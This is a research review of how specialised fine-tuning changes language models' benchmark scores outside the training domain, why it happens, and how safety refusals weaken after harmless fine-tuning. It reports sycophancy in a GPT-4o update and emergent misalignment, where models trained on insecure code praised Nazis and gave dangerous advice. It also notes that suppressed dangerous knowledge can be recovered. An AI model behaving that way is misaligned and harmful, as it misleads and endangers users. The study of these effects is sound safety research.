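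Repeating the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raised the out-of-domain average by 1.4 points instead of lowering it, helped by a jump from 20 to 54 on MedQA. Judged by the average alone, this would be the most successful transfer in the experiment, but the score on MBPP, which tests writing short programs, fell from 56 to 40.

The order of training can also matter. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports RL experiments on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. A model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. Training on mathematics or science did little for logic, leaving accuracy at roughly 30%, compared with about 97% after training on logic problems.

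### Fourteen subjects after 817 mathematics examples

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause large drops. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models by SFT on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and compared scores before and after on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows six of the subjects, in percentage points.

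| Subject | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| Business | −0.12 | −4.43 | −1.27 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse in all 14 subjects, losing an average of 2.7 points, less than a quarter of its loss in engineering. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct lost an average of 1.5 points, about a sixth of its loss in engineering. Someone who saw only those averages might reasonably accept the losses.

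All three models fell most in engineering, so part of the pattern seems to come from the training data, but the rest varies by model. Business was the least affected subject for Llama but lost more than four points for Qwen, and law was the other way round. A developer therefore can't assume a subject is safe just because a different model kept its score there after the same training. Two of the three models also lost a little in mathematics, the subject of the training set, perhaps because long worked solutions are poor practice for multiple-choice questions.

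### An average over the models that improved

A study can also make fine-tuning look better by leaving models out of its average. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) tested nine models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 short multiple-choice questions covering 16 topics, such as counting, extracting email addresses and classifying sentiment. It then fine-tuned some of the models on 80% of the questions and tested those models on 108 others. The mean improvement was 17.59 points.

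That mean covers five models, which gained between 5.6 and 26.9 points each. Cersosimo describes them in one place as the models "with positive observed gains" and in another as the only ones "with completed fine-tuning runs". By the first description, the other four models (Qwen3.5 2B, Granite 3.3 2B, Zephyr 3B and OLMo2 1B) may have been fine-tuned without improving, whereas by the second they had no completed results to include. The paper gives no fine-tuned results for these four. If all four had been fine-tuned and their scores had stayed the same, the mean gain over nine models would have been 9.8 points.

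Even among the five, the gains were uneven. Classification, mystery puzzles and counting improved most, while following constraints and choosing the best summary showed weak or negative changes. All 16 topics were in the training data, so these would be losses inside the training domain. They are very uncertain, because the 108 test questions average about seven per topic. The summary topic had only about five, so a single question could move its score by 20 points. The overall gain is probably overstated, since the benchmark's 1,085 questions come from just 158 distinct stems, so many test questions must closely resemble training questions.

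### Medicine, law, finance and languages

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *CapTrack*. The team, led from the research arm of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tested them with material from 28 benchmarks. They report each change as a proportion of the starting score, not in points.

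After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. Multilingual ability was generally among the weakest points. The Llama models lost up to 29.4% on it after supervised fine-tuning, although the Gemma models were largely unaffected.

Thede and colleagues found that the training method made a large difference. Under matched conditions, the average decline was 12.7% for SFT and 2.7% for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Some of the declines they count, such as shorter answers, are a matter of taste, but the Llama models' 13.5% loss in instruction following after SFT is harder to dismiss. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a comparable result for ordinary SFT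 on medical data, which lowered an average over three general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3. Training on tool use lowered a similar average from 81.1 to 74.8.

Drops also occur within medicine. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on medical questions, and the average score across five medical benchmarks rose for all six. EuroLLM-22B's average rose by 0.66 points, although its MedQA score fell from 66.6 to 63.2. A gain of more than four points on PubMedQA offset this drop. The largest model, Apertus-70B, improved on all five benchmarks. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the losses in general abilities as mild but acknowledge that instruction following got worse in some models.

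Fine-tuning can lower a model's performance even in a field that seems a natural extension of the training domain. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned to answer questions about financial regulations. All three improved at that task, but two got worse on Australian legal texts, with Qwen falling from 0.642 to 0.581 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned Gemma-2 kept writing the terse answers that suit questions about a rulebook, which left out nearly everything important in a long court judgment.

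Averages over models also hide differences. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) covers three small models fine-tuned for healthcare, finance or law. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scores fell by 1.7 points on average. Gemma-2 2B lost about six points after healthcare or finance training but at most 1.6 after legal training. Llama 3.2 1B improved by about two points after legal or finance training.

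### Cases of broad improvement

Some specialised training improves a wide range of results. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out long office tasks with software tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. They used 363 tasks, first for SFT and then for RL. None involved software engineering. The model improved on all five external benchmarks:

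| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | repairing real software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | work at a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The gains in software work are the most impressive because they suggest the model learned habits that are useful in more than one field. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, it ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. Mehta and colleagues also broke down two benchmarks by category, using an earlier round of evaluation. All seven Toolathlon categories improved, by between 4.1 points for campus tasks and 16.5 for office tasks, where the reference model had scored zero. On BFCL-V4, three categories improved by 2.6 to 5.1 points, while two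 others, including one on hallucination, got slightly worse.

This is good evidence that narrow training doesn't have to harm performance elsewhere, but it comes from a single training run without error margins. All five benchmarks also test agents that use tools or code, so they wouldn't reveal a loss in medicine, law or languages other than English. Toolathlon is the closest to the training tasks, some of which used the same tool software.

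Other positive results come from more conventional fine-tuning. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) trained two models on German law. One version of Gemma 3 12B gained two to three points on science questions and fell from 71.6 to 71.0 on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B changed by less than two points on every test. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), eight models were trained on German clinical text and then merged with their originals. The merged models matched or beat the originals' average on general German benchmarks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) finds that RL on constructing mathematical counterexamples raised scores in every domain of the paper's own test and on four outside mathematics benchmarks.

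These results show that a developer can specialise a model without a general collapse, but they are weaker evidence that nothing was lost. The legal study's general tests are all multiple-choice, the clinical study bases its conclusion on averages, and the third study's outside tests are all mathematical. Thede and colleagues' 80-billion-parameter model would also have passed a check based on MMLU-Pro and IFEval.

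### How common are large drops, and do they occur in frontier models?

The studies report changes of fairly similar size. Average scores outside the training domain usually rose or fell by less than about six points, and often by less than three. Drops on a single benchmark or subject can be several times larger. Of the 18 models that Hu and colleagues tested, 12 lost at least ten points on one or more of the 16 benchmarks, counting those inside the training domain. Those 12 include three of the six models whose out-of-domain average had significantly improved.

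The two-thirds figure describes only these 18 models and can't be used to estimate how often specialised fine-tuning causes such a drop. The models are a selection of popular downloads, several share a reference model, and some of the largest losses probably reflect answers in the wrong form. Studies with more benchmarks are also more likely to find a large drop, so a study with four general exams will tend to report fewer. The safer conclusion is that a large drop on some test is common enough that developers should expect one and check for it.

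None of these studies tests a leading closed model, and most use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If larger models reliably kept more of their abilities, these results would be a poor guide to frontier models. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and loss of ability from 4 to 80 billion parameters, except that smaller models lost more accuracy when citing sources. Hu and colleagues found no clear trend either, though they compared only four model families. In two of these, the larger version did worse out-of-domain than the smaller one, possibly because its reference model was stronger, which left more room for a drop.

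Frontier models also differ from small open models in more than size. Their developers usually train on many domains together or in sequence, as the Amazon team did with Rufus-Air, and can add data wherever they notice a loss. That should make a collapse like OREAL-32B's on HumanEval less likely, at least on well-known benchmarks. It offers less protection to abilities that few people test, such as the multilingual ability that fell by 16% in an 80-billion-parameter model. Small open models can therefore show which kinds of drop are possible and where to look for them, but not how often they occur in frontier models. To show that, developers would have to publish scores by domain from before and after each stage of training.

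## Why does training on one domain lower scores on another?

Fine-tuning a model on mathematics can lower its score on a law test in two ways. It can damage the model's knowledge of law, because the same parameters handle both subjects. It can also change how the model answers, so that it scores lower even though it still has the knowledge. It is much easier to measure how far a model differs from its reference model than to tell whether the knowledge is gone.

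### How an update for one task reaches the others

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of training examples. In SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answers. A program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and the full list of these responses is called the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With parameters $\theta$, step size $\eta$ and gradient $g_{\text{math}}$, the update is

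$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{math}} .$$

Law questions have a loss too, with its own gradient $g_{\text{law}}$. For a small step, the law loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{law}} \approx -\eta\,\left(g_{\text{law}}\cdot g_{\text{math}}\right),$$

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on mathematics also helps with law, and if it is negative, law gets worse. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with gradients (2, 1) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for law. The sum is −1, so the step lowers the mathematics loss by about 5η and raises the law loss by about η.

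The update depends only on the mathematics gradient. The batch contains no law questions, so the program never calculates the law loss, and the training curve falls just as smoothly whether or not a step raises that loss. The method Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017 corrects any step for which the sum is negative, but it needs stored examples of each task it protects.

Training only on correct examples can still cause forgetting, because each example also teaches a style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can give the same correct answer in several styles. Fitting the style of new examples can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL avoids this in the idealised case because it rewards all correct answers equally. The classifier produces only one token, so the analysis doesn't establish how much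 forgetting correct examples cause in a large model.

If gradients determine which domains gain and which lose, similar domains should help each other. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having one model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in each domain, using a measure that is zero for identical patterns. Mathematics and code were closest, at 0.18. Mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions were 0.29 apart, and code and knowledge-intensive questions 0.69. These distances fit the gains they saw between mathematics and code, but they also imply that training on code should harm knowledge questions more than training on mathematics does. In their controlled experiment, however, the code-trained copy lost an unweighted average of 0.8 points across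 the five knowledge benchmarks, and the mathematics-trained copy lost 1.4. Both losses are small, but similarity of reasoning doesn't seem to reliably predict which domain is at risk.

### Measuring drift from the reference model

Researchers usually measure drift by comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model gives token $y$ the probability $P(y)$ and the reference model gives it $Q(y)$, then

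$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If a reference model gives two possible next tokens a 50% chance each and fine-tuning changes this to 60/40, the divergence is 0.02 (with natural logarithms). A change to 70/30 gives 0.08, and a change to 90/10 gives 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a somewhat different number, so papers have to state which order they use.

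Huan and colleagues measured this divergence for the models they trained on mathematics. On MATH500, it was 0.372 for the SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning and 0.084 for the RL model. On the instruction-following test IFEval, it was 0.283 for the SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model. The SFT model had therefore drifted a long way even on requests unlike its training data.

They also recorded where the reference model would have ranked each token the new model wrote. The average shift was 10.6 places for the same SFT model and just under one place for the RL model. In one example, the prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. Fourteen tokens in the RL model's answer had changed rank, including the brackets. In the SFT model's answer, 158 tokens had changed rank, many of them words used in working through a problem, such as "Wait" and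 "Alternatively". A longer answer has more tokens that could change rank, so these counts exaggerate the contrast, but the SFT model did use wording from mathematical problem-solving in an email.

Drift in a model's internal representations is harder to interpret. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Huan and colleagues gave the models the same questions before and after training, reduced the hidden states to two dimensions, and measured how far their average position had moved.

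| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, non-thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

The RL model moved least in every column, and the paper treats this as a reason for its better scores. The last column, which covers non-reasoning questions, gives this weak support. The thinking model and the RL model moved almost equally far there, yet the thinking model lost about 25 points and the RL model gained more than 7. The non-thinking model moved three times as far as the thinking model but lost fewer points. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two may have discarded whatever caused these differences in scores.

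### Does reinforcement learning avoid the damage?

Huan and colleagues conclude from such results that RL largely preserves abilities outside the training domain. But Hu and colleagues found that most of their 18 RL models got worse outside their training domains. Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference in forgetting between SFT and RL that they reported the two together.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same problems, using SFT for some and RL for others. Hu and colleagues compared RL models with their own reference models and had no SFT models trained on the same data, so their results can't show whether SFT would have done more harm. Harmon and colleagues compared published models that differed in training data, size and starting point as well as in method. One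 of their worst cases of forgetting was a mathematics model trained with RL, which sometimes produced random text in several languages.

Huan and colleagues also started from a raw text predictor, so RL may have improved its scores elsewhere by teaching it how to answer test questions. Before RL, the model scored only 10% on CoQA, which is hard to explain by a lack of ability because the answers are in a passage it has just read. Harmon and colleagues found large gains in mathematics and logic in models trained from raw predictors, and they similarly attribute much of this to better instruction following.

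If this explanation is right, the gains outside the training domain should mostly disappear when RL starts from a model that already follows instructions. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained instruction-tuned models on one task at a time and measured the average change on five others, including two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger model. The figures are changes in percentage points.

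| Starting model | Trained on | SFT, target | SFT, elsewhere | RL, target | RL, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| | general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| | arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| | general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
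| | arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The gains outside mathematics have indeed disappeared, with no RL model improving by more than half a point. But the gap between RL and SFT is as wide as before. Better elicitation can therefore explain why Huan and colleagues' RL model improved outside mathematics, but not why its scores didn't drop as the SFT models' scores did.

Chen and colleagues tested whether SFT looked bad here only because it made larger updates, using models trained on their own correct answers. A learning rate (step size) ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but the models then scored lower on the target, even with five times as many passes through the data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) made a broader comparison, training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings to find the best trade-offs each method could reach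 between new and earlier abilities. As the models improved at mathematics, science questions or tool use, their scores on earlier abilities stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the models were trained on mathematics.

Both papers judge forgetting mainly by an average over several benchmarks, which could hide a drop on any one benchmark. Hu and colleagues' mathematics-trained copy lost only 1.8 points on average outside mathematics, but 7 points in finance. In a run they tested at intervals, the average loss grew from 0.3 points after 100 steps to 1.5 after 1,200. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RL caused negligible loss of instruction following in models from the same DeepSeek family. This is compatible with the drop in finance, since a model can follow a requested format and still answer finance questions incorrectly.

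The evidence suggests that RL lowers scores in other domains less than supervised fine-tuning does when both start from the same model and train on the same task, but it doesn't show that RL is safe for every domain.

### Why training on a model's own answers may forget less

RL is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, in many different wordings. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to remove the wrong answers and scale up the probabilities of the right ones in proportion. The divergence of the new distribution over whole answers from the old one is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If SFT instead makes the model always reproduce one outside solution that it would have written once in a million attempts, the model also solves the problem, but the divergence is log(1,000,000), or about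 13.8.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it stays closer to the starting model. They prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting point, under simplifying conditions that real neural networks don't meet. They then tested the idea on a small network that could already classify digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In their language models, the figure was 71%.

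The size of the parameter change was a much poorer guide, accounting for 34% to 58% depending on the measure, and changes in hidden states accounted for about 55% at most. As the gradient calculation would suggest, a small parameter change in the wrong direction can make the outputs for clothing worse, even though a large change can leave them unaffected.

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on which answers the model is trained on. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also compared four methods of training on science questions, which differed in whether they used the model's own answers and whether they included wrong answers as negative examples. The two that used the model's own answers preserved earlier abilities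 better, and negative examples made little difference.

Chen and colleagues also attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the explicit penalty on drift that many RL methods include made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler RL algorithm learned less but in most cases forgot about as little. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers before each pass through the data.

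Their results are harder to reconcile with the KL explanation. They report that the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. They also trained models by SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote before training. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, those answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, so they should have been almost ideal training data. Yet the models forgot far more than those trained with RL. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample pushes a model towards those particular answers instead of the whole range it could have given. If so, it matters both that the model wrote the answers and that it wrote them during training.

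Other tests of the KL explanation have had mixed results:

- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew during fine-tuning on school mathematics, with larger models losing less.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link after training on one dataset, but often the reverse after training on biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six models.
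- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found an RL model that had drifted further than an SFT model in its outputs and still forgot less.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. They identified a set of heads that the original model relied on and found that 72.5% of them were still in use after RL, compared with 59.0% after SFT. However, they identified these heads using chemistry questions, which are close to the new task, so the result doesn't show that the heads behind older abilities survived. The RL model was also the SFT model with further training, so the comparison tests the effect of adding RL to SFT.

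In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to the claim that RL resists forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which models had probably seen in their original training and could therefore retain easily. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts, and found substantial forgetting with both RL and SFT. In their experiments, the usual penalty on drift didn't prevent forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

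Their explanation returns to the missing law questions. The usual penalty measures divergence on the new task, but forgetting depends on divergence on the old ones. For two successive tasks, they prove that

$$\left|\text{change in old-task score}\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on old-task questions. The formula identifies the right quantity to watch, but it guarantees very little for answers of ordinary length. With scores from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.019, the value Huan and colleagues measured for RL on instruction following, it allows a loss of 97 points.

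Luo et al. mostly measure the loss of skills that a model has just acquired, while Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. measure the loss of abilities it had before the experiment began. Recently acquired skills may be easier to lose, but they are often the ones that matter to a developer who trains in many stages.

### Is the ability gone, or does the test miss it?

All these studies count a wrong or unreadable answer as forgetting, even if the model still has the ability. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure. When they read individual answers, they found that some reasoning models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, while others replied with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. The measured forgetting therefore depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted answers. Showing a few examples of the expected format in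 the prompt reduced the problem for models trained further on large bodies of code or mathematics.

Scores below chance are another sign that a model's answers are in a form the scoring program can't handle, because a model that has lost all knowledge of a subject should still do about as well as guessing. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Skywork-o1-8B scored only 7% on TabFact after RL and fell from 27% to 2.5% on the multiple-choice exam MedQA, while improving at school mathematics and at writing short programs. Most likely, the program could no longer score the form of its medical and table answers.

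Hu and colleagues' finance model, Fino1-8B, is a less clear case. Their text reports a fall from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA. Each question has three possible answers, so both scores would be far below guessing. The full results in the same paper give 32.6% and 12.8%, which suggests a misplaced decimal point in the text. On those figures, the reference model did about as well as guessing, and only the fine-tuned model did much worse. The drop is poor evidence that finance training erased medical knowledge, because the reference model's score showed little such knowledge in the first place.

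A model may score lower on another domain after fine-tuning because it stops using an ability it still has. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) suggests that a model in effect infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. If so, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old behaviour back. Because fine-tuning data is mostly in English, Kotha et al. translated prompts into other languages, which recovered some of the suppressed behaviour.

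Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They use "spurious forgetting" for a drop in score that occurs because the connection between a task and the knowledge it needs has weakened, although the model still has the knowledge. A typical sign is that a little retraining restores the score, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such quick recoveries. Quick recovery suggests that the knowledge survived, but the retraining has to use different facts from the test. Otherwise the model may just be relearning the answers.

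Changes in format probably don't explain every loss. A model that stops giving option letters should do worse in every subject that uses them. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 817 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost almost 10 points in engineering and only 0.2 in law on the same multiple-choice exam. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that forgetting after instruction tuning was concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge. Such uneven losses look more like damage to particular abilities, although engineering questions may also need longer working, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

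### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute over this distinction concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading deployed model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June 2023 versions. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

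The first version of the study used only prime numbers and reported an even larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the June model nearly always answered that it was not. Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the usual answer looked like a loss of ability. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study had not shown it had become less able. They made the same point about the study's coding test, where the June model had added formatting marks around its programs that stopped them from running directly.

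The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites. Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on that test, so the critics' account fits the June result but not the March one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the fall to the June model being less likely to work step by step when asked. This is also a change in behaviour, but it lowered accuracy. To find out whether the June model still had the ability, someone would have needed to get it to write out the steps and then check its answers.

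### Why the difference matters to developers

Users can reasonably judge a model by the answers they get, at least until somebody gives them a prompt that works.

Developers need to know why a score dropped because the fix depends on the cause. If the model has only stopped using the expected format, a clearer prompt, a scoring program that accepts more formats, or a short round of training may be enough. If it has lost medical knowledge, those changes won't restore it, and the developer would have to train on medical material again or return to an earlier checkpoint.

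Mistaking suppressed knowledge for lost knowledge is more serious when the developer wanted to remove that knowledge. Fine-tuning may seem to have erased what a model knows about making a weapon when it has only made the model less likely to use it. A translated prompt or a little further training could then draw it out.

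## Can specialised training weaken safe behaviour while capability scores hold?

Hu and colleagues measured transfer with 16 benchmarks, and Huan and colleagues used 12. None of these benchmarks includes dangerous requests that a model ought to refuse, so their averages can't show a loss of safety. Most studies of safe behaviour measure refusals, although safe behaviour covers more than that. For example, an update to GPT-4o in 2025 made it agree with users too readily. To measure refusals, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests, and a program or a second model judges each answer. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is called the harmfulness rate or, in some papers, the attack success rate.

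### Harmless data, harmful answers

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this rate can rise even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score, before and after one pass through the training data.

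| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not have detected the loss of safety. Both models' safety declined more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other categories, a difference that a single safety score would hide.

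These were general datasets, but later studies found similar losses after training on particular domains. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much less likely to refuse harmful requests in three safety tests. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attack success rates for 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models rose after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Both papers propose ways to prevent the loss, which is some reason to choose settings where it is large.

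*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* found a much smaller effect. Among models that had started with safety training, compliance with a set of 200 harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points after training on healthcare, legal or financial data. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. A scoring error had at first made the damage to Llama 3.2 1B look several times worse. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed every refusal written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

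*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares existing medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Within that overall result, safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models but declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

### Why some studies find little or no loss

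Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but its level depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Because runs that differ only in their seed can end up nine percentage points apart, a single run can't establish a three-point effect.

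A later study from the same Canadian institute was more reassuring. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when the models were usually best at their new task, both 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before training. Qwen-3-4B gave fewer, and only Llama-3.2-1B gave more on average.

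The two studies used different judges, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. Fraser and colleagues counted every answer that fulfilled the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. An answer can comply with a harmful request and still contain nothing dangerous. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to the models they had trained on Alpaca, the measured effect of training differed between the two.

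Llama Guard also made an error that exaggerated the harm. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered unsafe requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though an answer like "B" would not help anyone commit fraud. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious regression but not a safety failure.

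The training method also matters. Fraser and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions reduced its safety only slightly, and far less than training on the original answers did. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics and code, with rewards from automatic checks, preserved safety on five benchmarks of adversarial requests. Both results fit evidence from other domains that models forget less when trained on their own answers.

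Models that do become less safe may still recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves this internal recognition intact but makes a model more compliant in general. The loss of safety would then be similar to the suppression that Kotha and colleagues describe. This would also explain why data with no harmful content is enough to weaken safety, since nearly every example in an instruction dataset shows a model complying with a request.

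### Emergent misalignment

Training on bad examples in one narrow field can also make a model behave badly in unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

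The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues' best-known figure is 20%, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Whether safe behaviour weakens also depends on the model and on the apparent purpose of the code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching.

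Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning might do. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Its bad answers rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test and by 13.4 points on their own set of 240 unfinished sentences. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs.

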